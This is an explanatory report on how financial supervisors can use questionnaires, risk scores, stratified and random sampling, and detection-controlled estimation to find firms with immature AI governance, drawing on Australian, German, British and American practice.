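# How supervisors can find the firms with the weakest AI practice: questionnaires, thematic reviews, risk scores and sampling

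## The supervisor's problem and the basic terms

Supervision is a public authority's continuing oversight of the firms it licenses. The authority collects data from them, reads their documents, visits some of them and orders changes where it finds problems. Supervisors have overseen banks, insurers and pension funds for decades, and now they also have to judge how these firms use artificial intelligence (AI), for example to score loan applicants, sort insurance claims or stop fraudulent payments. No authority can examine every firm closely every year, so it has to choose which ones to examine before it knows where the bad practice is.

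In Australia, for example, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) oversees the financial soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds. At 31 March 2026 it supervised 329 firms: 128 deposit-taking institutions, 53 trustees of superannuation funds (Australian workplace pensions), 88 general insurers, 32 life insurers and friendly societies, and 28 health insurers. APRA's *Corporate Plan 2026-27* (2026) budgets for 900 staff, down from 907 the year before. They also write capital rules, collect statistics and prepare for crises, so AI specialists can only be a small part of the total. In the same plan, APRA promises firms more frequent and deeper engagement on AI. In late 2025 it looked closely at AI in selected large firms, according to its April letter to the industry (APRA, 2026). The trade publication InvestorDaily put their number at 11, or about one supervised firm in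 thirty.

German figures come closer to a count of specialists. Germany's statute implementing the European Union's AI Act took effect on 29 July 2026 and made the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, the market surveillance authority for AI (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The government's bill, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesregierung, 2026), estimates 33.2 posts for the Bundesnetzagentur's specialist tasks and 1,879,980 minutes of work a year for AI surveillance at the financial supervisor BaFin. Elsewhere the bill equates eight posts with 768,000 minutes, so BaFin's share is about 20 full-time posts. Under the bill, these would cover 25 categories of institution, including banks, insurers, payment firms and crypto-asset service providers. The government also expected a shortage of AI specialists and used it as an argument against spreading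 the work over more authorities.

Weak AI practice is hard to see from outside a firm. A shortage of capital shows up in the returns that every bank files, but there is no comparable ratio for poor control of AI. Customers who are refused a loan may never learn that a model scored their application, and a firm can easily write a paragraph about responsible AI in its annual report whether or not its controls are good. Sometimes the firm's own managers cannot see the problem either. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which polices how financial firms treat their customers, asked a group of firms for lists of their AI uses. Some needed extra time to compile one, according to ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024).

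### What counts as immature AI practice

A firm has immature AI practice if it uses AI in ways that affect customers or operations without governance and controls proportionate to those effects. Governance is how the firm decides what AI it may use and who is accountable for it. Controls are practical safeguards, such as tests before launch, human review of doubtful cases, monitoring, and a way to switch the system off.

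The definition describes a mismatch between a firm's use of AI and its governance of that use, so weak governance alone does not meet it. A lender with no AI policy or committee that uses a model to help refuse applicants is a target. A small mutual bank that also lacks both but uses no AI is not, and visiting it would waste scarce time. ASIC drew this distinction when it placed firms on a grid that compared the extent of their AI use with the maturity of their governance, graded from "latent" to "strategic and centralised". It marked heavy use with immature governance as the greatest risk, requiring immediate action, and light use with immature governance as low risk, requiring only caution.

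The supervisor therefore has to measure two things, and a mistake about either one puts the firm in the wrong place. Use is often the harder one to measure. APRA noted that AI increasingly comes embedded in software, platforms and developer tools, so a firm may honestly but wrongly report that it uses none. ASIC deliberately counted long-established statistical techniques as AI, because a model that has run for years can still harm customers if nobody monitors it. The two Australian authorities also focus on different effects. ASIC looked at uses that affect consumers and left out back-office functions, whereas APRA is also concerned with critical operations. An AI tool that writes code for a bank's payment system would probably have fallen outside ASIC's review, even though a serious failure in that system could stop payments.

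A firm can also become immature if its governance doesn't keep up with its use of AI. Governance that suited two models in 2023 may be far too weak for forty today. An assessment of AI practice therefore goes out of date faster than most supervisory judgements about a firm.

Most signs of weak AI practice are mundane. One is the lack of an AI inventory, the firm's own register of its AI models and use cases. A use case is one application of one or more models to a specific task. Without an inventory, the compliance officer has to email department heads to find out what AI the firm runs when the supervisor asks. Another sign is the lack of a named owner. For example, marketing bought the chatbot and the IT department hosts it, but nobody has clear authority to take it offline when it misinforms customers about their insurance cover. A third sign is that monitoring stopped at launch. For example,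 a fraud model went live in March and customers' habits had changed by autumn, but nobody counts the genuine payments it now blocks.

A firm may also rely on a supplier's model that nobody in the firm understands. ASIC described a lender that used a score from a model built on a third-party platform in its credit decisions. About ten months after launch, an internal report to a senior committee called the model a "black box", with critical documentation missing and no proper monitoring process. The lender kept using it for several more months before switching to a simpler one.

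APRA now expects firms to keep an inventory, to assign ownership from design to decommissioning, and to be able to understand how a supplier's model behaves, which gives its inspectors specific expectations to check firms against. But none of these signs proves that a firm's practice is strong or weak, because a firm with two models may manage them well without an inventory, and another may keep a thorough inventory but never check what the listed models produce.

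### Firms, use cases and decisions

Supervisors can sample firms, use cases within a firm, or the individual decisions that a use case produces or supports, such as a loan refusal, the outcome of a claim or a chatbot's answer.

ASIC's review shows how much the choice of level matters. ASIC selected 23 firms, which reported 624 use cases. It reviewed detailed information on all of a firm's use cases if there were few, and on a subset if there were many. It did not test what individual models did to consumers. ASIC could therefore judge whether a firm was ready to manage the risks of its AI, but not whether the credit model had refused the wrong people, which would require checking a sample of individual decisions.

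Checking more decisions per use case, or more use cases per firm, leaves less time to cover other use cases and firms. Fifty decisions in each of three use cases at ten firms already add up to 1,500 decisions to check. A good result also applies only to the use case checked, so fifty sound credit decisions are no evidence about the claims model at the same firm.

Each level needs its own sampling frame, the list from which the supervisor draws the sample. Anything missing from it cannot be sampled. For firms, the frame is the register of licences, which the authority keeps itself and can trust. For use cases, it is normally the AI inventory, which the firm wrote. For decisions, it is the system's logs, if the firm kept them. The quality of the list therefore tends to fall as the supervisor moves from firms to use cases to decisions.

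A firm's AI inventory is an unreliable basis for sampling, because the firms with the worst practice are the most likely to have gaps in theirs. One firm's policy required every model to be in a central register, but while answering a request from ASIC, the firm found models that were missing from it. Before then, even a perfectly drawn sample from the register would have missed them. Counts of use cases are also unreliable. Some firms gave ASIC one use case per line, while some larger firms put several on a line. ASIC mostly counted lines, so its counts were not fully comparable across firms.

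### Samples, prevalence and hit rates

In a random sample, every unit on the frame has a known chance of selection. The chances need not be equal, so a supervisor might take every large bank and one in ten of the small ones, and correct for the difference afterwards. Because the chances are known, the supervisor can use the sample to estimate results for the whole frame, within a margin of error. In a purposive sample, the supervisor picks firms by judgement, such as the biggest firms, the heaviest users of AI, or those that have worried their supervisors before. Such a sample may be right for the job, but its results have no statistical basis for being projected to the firms left out.

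People easily confuse purposive samples with representative ones. InvestorDaily called the 11 firms in APRA's exercise "representative entities". That is reasonable in everyday speech, but APRA described the firms as selected and large, which makes them a purposive sample. ASIC stated explicitly that its sample of 23 firms was not representative and that it had picked firms it thought most likely to be using AI.

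Prevalence is the share of all firms that have the weakness. Sensitivity is the chance that an inspection detects the weakness in a firm that has it. The hit rate is the share of inspected firms in which the supervisor finds the weakness.

An invented example shows how these terms relate. Suppose 30 of 300 firms have immature AI practice, a prevalence of 10%. The supervisor has time for 30 inspections, and an inspection detects the weakness two times in three. Assume also, optimistically, that inspectors never judge a sound firm to be weak. If the supervisor picks 30 firms at random, it can expect to inspect three weak firms and detect two of them, a hit rate of about 7%. If it instead uses good intelligence to pick 30 firms of which 15 are weak, it can expect to detect about ten, a hit rate of 33%.

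The targeted round is plainly the better use of the inspectors' time, but it is a very poor guide to the industry. Projecting its 33% hit rate to all 300 firms would give an estimate of 100 weak firms, when there are 30. The random round gives an estimate of about 20, which is too low but much closer, because inspectors missed a third of the weak firms they visited. The targeted round also leaves 20 weak firms undetected, including 15 that inspectors never visited and five that they visited without noticing the weakness. A high hit rate shows that the supervisor chose well which firms to inspect, but it does not on its own indicate how many weak firms remain.

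### Three aims that call for different samples

A supervisor may want to find the firms with the weakest AI practice, learn how common weak practice is, or deter firms from letting their practice deteriorate. One programme of inspections can serve all three aims to some degree, but the best sample is different for each.

To find the worst firms, the supervisor should use everything it knows about firms and inspect those where it expects problems. A purposive sample suits this, as does a risk score, which is a number or grade used to rank firms for attention before inspection. Inspectors should be free to follow leads and drop unproductive lines of inquiry.

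Estimating prevalence requires nearly the opposite approach. The supervisor needs a random sample large enough to give a tolerable margin of error, and inspectors have to examine every firm in the same way, even when a visit is clearly unlikely to find anything. Many visits will find nothing, which makes them hard to defend to a minister or a budget committee, but a supervisor that has never done this cannot tell whether it is dealing with five bad firms or fifty.

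Deterrence has to work on firms that supervisors don't visit. A manager deciding whether to pay for model monitoring will consider how likely an inspection is, whether inspectors would notice that monitoring was missing, and what would follow if they did. If the supervisor always inspects the largest firms, a mid-sized firm can work out that it won't be inspected. Giving every firm some chance of selection removes that assurance, provided firms know about it. Publicity can also reach firms that inspections don't. For example, APRA sent its observations on a few large firms to every firm it regulates, and warned of stronger supervisory action, and enforcement where appropriate, against those that fail to manage AI risks.

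A supervisor could also use a mixed design. With 30 inspections, it could choose 24 firms by expected risk and draw six at random from the rest. Six firms are far too few for a useful estimate of prevalence, but the random draw gives every firm a chance of being inspected and will occasionally find a weak firm that the supervisor had ranked near the bottom for risk.

### From questionnaire to inspection

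Supervisors usually start with broad checks that take few resources and move to narrower ones that take more. They send a questionnaire to all firms or a large group of them. They use the answers, and whatever else they know, to choose some firms for a desk review, in which they examine documents and data such as the inventory, policies, test reports and committee minutes without visiting the firm. A smaller number then receive an on-site inspection, with interviews, system demonstrations and tests of files. The Bundesregierung listed much the same tasks for BaFin in its bill: requests for information, analysis of documents, and inspections, with investigations and checks on corrective measures where needed. The order can vary. ASIC collected data and documents from all 23 of its firms and then held meetings with 12, and a serious complaint can lead supervisors to inspect a firm without taking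 the earlier steps.

The example of an AI inventory shows what each step can detect. On the questionnaire, a firm ticks the box to say it has one. At the desk review, the supervisor reads the inventory and notices that the column for owners is half empty. On site, an inspector asks the claims team what tools they use and hears about one that is not in the inventory. Sensitivity generally rises with each step, and so does the cost per firm. But each step depends on the selection made at the one before, so a firm that overstates its controls in the questionnaire may never reach the inspector who would have found out, unless the supervisor also sends some firms forward regardless of their answers.

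## The statistics of finding a few weak firms among many

Suppose a supervisor oversees 400 firms and has enough staff to inspect 30 a year. Twenty of the firms have immature AI practice, but the supervisor doesn't know how many do. Assume for now that an inspection always detects immature practice and never gives a false alarm.

If the supervisor draws its 30 firms at random, the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement from a finite list, gives its chance of visiting at least one weak firm. For a list of N firms with d weak ones among them, and a sample of n firms, the formula is:

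P(at least one weak firm) = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only sound firms. In the example it is C(380, 30) / C(400, 30), or about 0.20, so the supervisor has about an 80% chance of visiting at least one weak firm. Raising that chance to 95% would take 55 inspections. The number hardly grows with the size of the industry. With 4,000 firms and 200 weak ones, fewer than 60 inspections would be enough.

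Much of this mathematics comes from animal health. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* applies the formula to a consignment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected. A border inspector who finds one infected salamander can turn back the whole consignment without knowing which others are infected. A financial supervisor can't reject a whole industry because one firm is weak, so it has to identify the particular weak firms, and random inspection is bad at that.

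A supervisor that inspects 30 of the 400 firms at random each year will reach an average of 30 × 20/400 = 1.5 of the 20 weak ones. It will reach none in about one year in five, exactly one in about one year in three, and four or more in about one year in twenty. To reach half of the weak firms on average, it would have to inspect 200 firms. To be 95% sure of reaching all of them, it would have to inspect 399, because a single firm left out at random has a 5% chance of being weak.

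Estimating the number of weak firms takes more inspections than detecting that some exist, but fewer than finding them all. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard formula for estimating a proportion in a finite population. In this example, the formula requires 214 inspections to estimate the 5% prevalence to within two percentage points, or between 12 and 28 weak firms. A supervisor with 30 inspections a year can therefore often establish that the industry has weak firms, but it cannot estimate well how common they are within that year, and it has almost no chance of finding most of them by random selection.

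### What a clean sample shows

Now suppose a round of inspections finds nothing wrong. The supervisor will want to know how common the weakness could still be.

If a share p of units is faulty and the supervisor draws units independently, each one has a chance of 1 − p of being sound, and n units in a row are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The supervisor wants a sample so large that a clean result would be surprising if the fault rate were as high as p. Setting the probability at 5% gives (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives:

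n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 5% of units are faulty, a supervisor needs to examine 59 to have at least a 95% chance of finding a fault. If 1% are faulty, it needs to examine 299. If the supervisor examines 59 units and finds no fault, it can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 5%, because if the rate were 5% or more, a sample of 59 would contain no faults at most one time in twenty.

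Examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, use this formula, which appears in the OCC's handbook *Sampling Methodologies* (2020). It ignores the size of the population, so it gives 59 where the hypergeometric formula gave 55 for the same 5%. The difference is larger for short lists. With 100 firms, five of them weak, 45 inspections are enough for a 95% chance of reaching a weak one. The OCC tells examiners to use its method only for populations of about 100 or more. It also tells them to fix the tolerable fault rate and the confidence level before they pick the items, since an examiner who could loosen the tolerance after seeing the results could make almost any sample pass.

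A sample of 59 units limits the fault rate to 5% only if it contains no faults. One fault raises the upper limit to about 8%. To allow for one fault and still keep the limit at 5%, a supervisor would have had to plan for 93 units. Samples of this size can therefore confirm with little work that faults are rare, but they give a poor estimate of the fault rate when faults are common.

The rule of three is a quick approximation that puts the upper limit after n clean results at roughly 3/n. It works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations with none can claim only that the risk is probably below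 3%.

Eypasch and colleagues stated the rule for samples of more than 30, and below that it soon becomes too pessimistic. After 30 clean inspections it gives a limit of 10%, against an exact figure of 9.5%. After ten it gives 30% against 26%, and after five it gives 60% against 45%. After two it gives 150%, which is impossible. The rule also does not account for the number of firms on the list. The hypergeometric formula does, and in the 400-firm example it shows that 30 clean inspections in a year would still be compatible with as many as 36 weak firms, nearly twice the true number.

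Even a correct upper limit can mislead a supervisor that treats it as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. Suppose the supervisor splits 30 clean inspections equally among banks, insurers and pension funds. The limit for each industry is 26%, and adding up the possible weak firms in each would suggest that up to 26% of all firms could be weak, although the same 30 inspections taken together give a limit of 9.5%. Ranking industries by their upper limits is also misleading, because when all inspections are clean, the industry with the fewest ranks worst whatever its firms are like.

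*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that people should combine a clean sample, one in which no problems were found, with what they already know: "It is better to be candid than conservative." If the supervisor's earlier knowledge is worth about as much as 20 inspections that found one weak firm, then 30 further clean inspections bring its best estimate of the share of weak firms down to 2%, with an upper limit of about 6%. However, supervisors have little earlier knowledge of AI practice, and if they start out too trusting, the result will be reassuring partly because of that assumption.

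### Inspections that miss weaknesses

The calculations so far assume that inspections are perfect. Real inspectors see the documents a firm gives them and talk to the people it puts forward, and they sometimes give a weak firm a good report. Suppose that an inspection of a weak firm has an 80% chance of detecting the weakness, a probability known as the inspection's sensitivity.

The 30 random inspections still reach 1.5 weak firms on average, but they now detect only 1.2. The chance of detecting at least one falls from 80% to about 72%, and the supervisor needs 69 inspections instead of 55 for a 95% chance. A clean sample is also weaker evidence that weak firms are rare, because inspections miss some of them. To allow for this, the supervisor multiplies p by the sensitivity in the sample-size formula.

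| Fault rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Clean units needed if inspections are perfect | Clean units needed at 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |

A supervisor can tolerate a moderate miss rate if it knows about it. False alarms can do more damage. If inspectors wrongly judge one sound firm in twenty to be weak, the 28.5 sound firms in an average sample produce about 1.4 false findings, more than the 1.2 correct ones. When a weakness is rare, even careful inspectors can be wrong about most of the firms they criticise. Cameron and Baldock extended the hypergeometric formula to cover both misses and false alarms, and *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* sets out their method.

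No sample can prove that an industry has no weak firms. That would take a perfect inspection of every firm. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* makes the same point about diseases in animal populations.

### Telling rare violations from poor detection

The 80% sensitivity was an assumption, and a supervisor usually doesn't know the true figure. The number of findings depends on prevalence multiplied by sensitivity, so finding the weakness at 4% of randomly chosen firms could mean that 5% of firms are weak and inspectors catch 80% of them, or that 8% are weak and inspectors catch half. In *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, Buechel and Muehlheusser make the general point that very different levels of misbehaviour can produce identical detection statistics if the intensity of monitoring also differs.

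The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a method for separating the two, which he called detection controlled estimation and set out in an article of that name, Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*. It uses two equations. One models the probability that a firm or taxpayer breaks the rules, given its characteristics. The other models the probability that the inspector notices, given who the inspector is and how complicated the case is. In the simplest version, in which an inspector finds either the whole violation or nothing, the two combine as follows:

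P(violation found) = P(violation) × P(detection, given a violation)

P(nothing found) = 1 − P(violation found)

A clean report can mean either that the firm complies or that the inspector missed a violation. The method estimates both equations together by choosing the values that best fit the whole record of inspections.

Much of the information comes from differences between inspectors. Suppose two inspectors each visit 100 comparable firms, assigned at random, and one finds eight weak firms while the other finds four. The firms are alike on average, so the gap most likely comes from the inspectors, and the second seems to detect about half as much as the first. But this comparison gives only the ratio of their detection rates. The share of weak firms would be 8% if the first inspector catches all of them, and 16% if the first catches half. Estimating the actual share requires either assumptions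 about the form of the equations or a decision to treat the best inspector as the standard.

Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, applied a refined version of the model to American tax audits from 1982 and 1985. In this version, an examiner can find part of the evasion on a tax return. In each year, 43 examiners had handled at least 15 cases in the sample, enough to estimate their individual detection rates. The rates varied widely and averaged about 50%, so examiners missed about as much evasion as they found. Feinstein warned that the absolute rates should be treated with caution, for the reason given above. The model also assumed that examiners never claim to find evasion where there is none.

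The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) still uses the method for its official estimates. The method raised the estimate of tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014–2016, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Nearly half of the official figure is therefore tax that no examiner found. The IRS measures its examiners against a hypothetical "best" examiner, so if all examiners miss the same scheme, the estimate leaves it out too. In a pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally found different problems than regular examiners did on the same returns, which suggests that examiners do share blind spots. GAO also found that the IRS had not investigated why its examiners missed so much, and that officials in the division that employs them were unfamiliar with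 the method.

The IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* describes an older check that didn't depend on a statistical model. In a 1976 study, auditors worked without the income records that employers, banks and others send to the tax authority. The IRS later compared those records with the audit results and found that for every dollar of recorded income the auditors had detected, they had missed another $2.28. Few AI supervisors have similar records, but they could compare past inspection reports with incidents that came to light afterwards.

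Feinstein's method also works for inspections of plants and firms. An earlier article, *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989), applied it to more than a thousand inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The supervisor in the example, who does 30 inspections a year, would need 33 years to do a thousand. Even to meet the IRS's minimum of about 15 audits per examiner, the supervisor would have to give all 30 inspections to two people, who would together detect about one weak firm in a typical year. An AI supervisor could more practically send a second team to some of the firms without telling it what the first team found. If the second team finds the weakness at only six of ten firms where the first team confirmed it, the second team's sensitivity is probably nearer 60% than 90%.

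### Strata and size

A simple random sample can, by chance, include too many firms of one kind and too few of another. In a stratified sample, the supervisor divides the list of firms into groups, or strata, and draws at random from each. This gives a more precise estimate when firms within a group resemble each other and the groups differ, as Stevenson explains. It also guarantees that every group gets some inspections.

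The supervisor then has to decide how many inspections each group gets. The simplest rule is to divide them in proportion to the number of units in each group. The OCC gives the example of a bank with 12,000, 5,000 and 3,000 loans from three channels. A sample of 29 splits into 18, 8 and 5 after rounding up, which makes 31. Another rule is to select firms in proportion to their size, such as their assets or number of customers, so that a firm with ten times the assets has about ten times the chance of selection. The two rules can produce almost opposite samples.

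Suppose 40 of the 400 firms are large and hold 90% of the industry's assets, while 360 small firms hold the other 10%. In each group 5% of firms are weak, so there are two weak large firms and 18 weak small ones. If the supervisor allocates its 30 inspections in proportion to the number of firms, three go to large firms and 27 to small ones. If it allocates them in proportion to assets, 27 go to large firms and three to small ones.

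| How the 30 inspections are divided | Large firms inspected | Small firms inspected | Weak large firms reached (of 2) | Weak small firms reached (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By number of firms | 3 | 27 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| By assets | 27 | 3 | 1.35 | 0.15 |

Both samples reach 1.5 weak firms on average, so the supervisor can't tell from the hit rate that anything is wrong. But when it chooses firms by assets, it has only a 14% chance in any year of visiting any of the 18 weak small firms, so it could believe for years that small firms have no problem with AI.

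Weighting by size is still reasonable if harm grows with size. In this example, the two weak large firms hold 4.5% of the industry's assets and the 18 weak small firms together hold 0.5%, so a supervisor worried about the stability of the financial system would accept missing more of the weak small firms to find the large ones. A supervisor worried about customers might not, because assets are a rough guide to how many people a firm's AI can hurt. A small lender that lets a model decide every application may affect more people than a large one that uses AI only to summarise meetings.

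A compromise is to set a minimum number of inspections for each group, such as 15 for large firms and 15 for small ones. The supervisor would then have to weight the results, because each small firm inspected represents 24 firms and each large one represents fewer than three. The weighting makes the estimated number of weak firms volatile, because each weak small firm found adds 24 to it.

### What a risk score adds

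A risk score directs inspections to the firms most likely to be weak, whereas stratifying and weighting only spread them sensibly. Suppose the supervisor ranks all 400 firms, and the top 40 contain ten of the 20 weak ones. One in four of the top 40 is then weak, against one in 36 of the rest. Thirty inspections drawn at random from the top 40 would include 7.5 weak firms on average, five times as many as a random sample of all firms. At 80% sensitivity, inspectors would detect an average of six.

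Three of every four firms this score flags are sound, and it misses half of the weak ones. It still helps the supervisor more than any realistic improvement in inspection technique, because perfect inspectors would only raise the yield of a random sample from 1.2 weak firms to 1.5. A useless score would put two weak firms in the top 40, as chance would, and the yield would drop back to 1.5, before allowing for weak firms that inspectors fail to detect. How good real scores are has to be judged from their track record.

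The gain also ends once the supervisor has inspected all 40 flagged firms. The next inspection has less than a 3% chance of reaching a weak firm, compared with 5% for a random draw at the start. The ten weak firms that weren't flagged are no easier to find than before, and repeating the same ranking next year won't help unless the supervisor has new information.

The mixed design described earlier, with 24 inspections chosen by risk from the top 40 firms and six drawn at random from the other 360, reaches only about 1.3 fewer weak firms than choosing all 30 by risk (6.2 instead of 7.5). The random inspections give the supervisor an independent but slow check on the risk score. If all six are clean, they can only show that fewer than about 39% of the unflagged firms are weak. After five years the supervisor has 30 such inspections, and if all are clean the limit falls below 10%.

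The IRS splits its research audits similarly, but with a larger random share. For tax year 2021 it drew 1,500 returns at random from groups that together covered the whole population, and chose another 2,500 because its models predicted a large change in tax. GAO reported that the total of 4,000 was well below the roughly 14,000 audited in earlier years, and IRS officials expected the smaller sample to make their overall estimate less certain.

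### What the calculations assume

All of these figures assume a complete sampling frame. If the supervisor samples only from the 300 firms that said in a questionnaire that they use AI, and eight of the 20 weak firms wrongly answered no, it will reach at most 12 weak firms, however many inspections it makes.

The sample-size formula also assumes that units are independent. It still works well for a random draw of whole firms that resemble each other, for instance because they share a supplier, since the draw itself is random. It works less well when the supervisor draws units in clusters. Five use cases from the same firm probably share a policy, a committee and a model-validation team, so the fifth adds less information than the first. Stevenson measures this loss with the design effect, 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of units taken from each cluster and ρ, the intracluster correlation,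 runs from 0 if units in a cluster are no more alike than units in general to 1 if they are identical. If the supervisor examines five use cases at each of 12 firms and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so the 60 use cases provide as much information as about 33 independent ones. Finding no faults in them then puts an upper bound on the fault rate of about 9% instead of 5%.

The earlier figure of 72% also assumes that inspectors' mistakes are independent, with each inspection having a 20% chance of missing the weakness. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the whole inspection method cannot detect it, for example because nobody on the team knows how to test a supplier's model. The chance of detecting at least one weak firm is then 64%, and no number of inspections can raise it above 80%.

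Finally, a sample is a reliable guide to current weaknesses only if firms' practice has not changed much by the time the supervisor reports the results. The OCC tells examiners that a result applies only to the period from which they drew the sample. The delay can be long. The IRS published its tax compliance estimates for 2014–2016 in October 2022, and its projection for 2021 generally assumed that people still complied at the old rates. That assumption may be fair for income tax, but it is much riskier for AI, because a firm can replace a model, or add ten, between an inspection and the published findings. A supervisor that pools five years of random inspections to get a usable sample relies on it most, because the first year's results may describe systems that firms stopped using years ago.

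## Supervisory questionnaires

A questionnaire lets a supervisor learn something about every firm before choosing which ones to inspect, but the firms write the answers. Firms with the worst AI practice have the most reason to make it sound better than it is, and they often know the least about the systems they run.

### Turning answers into a list of firms

A supervisor that uses a questionnaire to select firms for inspection should require every firm on the licence register to answer, including those that believe they use no AI. One page of questions is enough for this last group, as long as a senior manager signs it. If answering is voluntary, the supervisor will probably hear mostly from firms that are proud of their AI, or at least organised enough to describe it.

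Factual questions are more useful than self-ratings for selecting firms. A firm that rates its own governance as "mature" is applying its own standard, which may well be low if the firm is badly run. Questions such as when the firm last tested its loan-scoring model, and who approved the result, are harder to answer vaguely. The firm can still answer them wrongly, but an inspector can check the answers against its files.

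Documents make answers easier to check, but reading the AI policies of 400 firms would take too long. A supervisor can instead ask each firm to name the document and page that support an answer, then request the documents from only some firms. Because firms don't know which of them will be picked, they all have a reason to answer accurately.

Next, the supervisor has to combine the answers into a score. It can multiply the number of models a firm uses to decide on customers' applications by the number of basic controls the firm lacks. A lender with ten such models and two missing controls would score 20, while a small mutual bank with no AI and none of five basic controls would score zero. Counting only the missing controls would wrongly rank the bank above the lender, with five points to the lender's two. Multiplying also pushes the biggest firms to the top, because they have the most models.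 Ranking firms within size groups, or sorting the number of models into a few bands, reduces that problem.

Some firms will answer late or not at all. Suppose that 300 of 400 firms reply on time, 60 reply after a reminder and 40 never reply. Thirty of the punctual firms (10%) and 15 of the late ones (25%) admit that they have no AI inventory. The total without one is then between 45 firms (11% of the industry), if all the silent firms have an inventory, and 85 (21%), if none of them does. The late firms are a rough guide to the silent ones, since they also had to be chased. If the same share of silent firms lack an inventory, that adds ten firms and brings the total to 55, or about 14%.

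A late reply can be innocent, such as when a compliance officer is on leave. It can also mean that the firm had to find out what AI it uses, as happened at some of the Australian firms that ASIC questioned. A short phone call will often establish the reason. If a firm still doesn't reply, supervisors should immediately start a desk review, because otherwise a firm with something to hide would do best not to answer.

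### The British surveys

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, surveyed firms about AI in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) presents the results of the third survey, which 118 firms answered. Fifty were UK banks and building societies, 19 were insurers and 18 were international banks. The other 31 were non-bank lenders, investment firms, payment companies and market infrastructure firms such as exchanges. The authorities did not publish how many firms they invited, so outsiders cannot calculate the response rate.

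Three quarters of the respondents were using AI, compared with 58% in 2022, and another 10% planned to start within three years. Part of the rise may come from differences in which firms answered. The figures for single sectors are even less reliable. Among insurers, 95% used AI, or 18 of 19 firms. Even if those 19 had been a random sample, the true share among all insurers could have been as low as 74%.

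The typical firm had nine use cases and expected to have 21 within three years. The median was 39 among the largest British banks and 49 among the largest international banks, so a score based on the number of use cases could easily do little more than identify the largest banks.

A third of the use cases came from outside suppliers, up from 17% two years earlier. In human resources and in risk and compliance, the share was nearly two thirds. The top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of those named, up from 18%. Respondents also expected the risk from embedded or "hidden" models, which firms may not notice they have, to be among the fastest growing over the next three years.

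The authorities also asked firms how well they understood the AI they used. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% reported only a partial understanding and 34% a complete one. The Bank of England attributed the gap in understanding largely to suppliers' models. Reporting partial understanding is a weak reason to visit a firm first, because a firm that says this about a bought-in model is probably being accurate. A firm that claims complete understanding of a dozen such models deserves at least as much suspicion. The self-rating becomes useful when the supervisor compares it with a fact, such as the share of the firm's models that come from suppliers.

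The answers on governance are just as hard to interpret. Of the firms using AI, 84% had at least one person accountable for their AI framework. A supervisor could reasonably start with the remaining firms, of which there are about 14. But most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies, so it may still be unclear who can switch a model off. Firms named executives most often, followed by developers and data scientists, and then the business staff who used the system.

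The authorities gave firms a list of 16 governance measures and asked which ones they used specifically for AI. More than half used nine or more. That count does not work as a score, because many firms control AI through general procedures. For example, 71% of respondents managed changes to data through general procedures, and only 16% had AI-specific ones. A bank with a strict, long-established process for all its models could report fewer of these measures than a firm that had just adopted a set of AI principles.

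Firms also rated the importance of their own use cases, and put 62% of them in the lowest of three categories. The authorities defined importance broadly, to include the number of customers affected and the effect on the firm's finances, but each firm applied the definition itself, so one lender could have rated a use case "low" that another would have rated "medium".

The published results are anonymised and grouped by sector, so outsiders can't use them to identify individual firms. They also can't tell whether the firms without an accountable person are the ones with the most automated decisions, which is the combination that would matter most. The authorities hold the individual answers and could check for this combination. But firms would probably be less frank in a research survey if they expected their answers to lead to inspections.

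The 2026 survey also covered agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little human input. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026), a note from the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the survey was voluntary and open until 31 July, with results expected by the end of the year, and encourages all firms to take part. An open invitation can attract more responses than a selected list, but the firms then select themselves, so the results will be a better guide to AI use at enthusiastic firms than to how common weak practice is.

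### The American insurance questionnaires

US states supervise insurers, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) develops common tools for them. In 2026 its working group on big data and AI tested four questionnaires, or exhibits, that supervisors can send to a named insurer and follow up. The working group first called them the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, but renamed them the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement because many people had found the old name confusing (NAIC, July 2026).

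The table summarises version 5.0, which the NAIC (2026) presented at the end of August.

| Exhibit | What the insurer supplies | What the supervisor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| A | Number of AI systems in each of 13 areas of business, how many are recent, and how many models directly affect consumers or have a material financial impact; a model inventory | Whether the insurer uses enough AI, in sensitive enough places, to justify more questions |
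| B | Its AI governance programme, as a narrative or a checklist | Who is responsible, and how the insurer says it tests and monitors AI |
| C | Fifteen items on each high-risk model, including its supplier, its limitations and the date of the last test | Whether the controls reach individual models |
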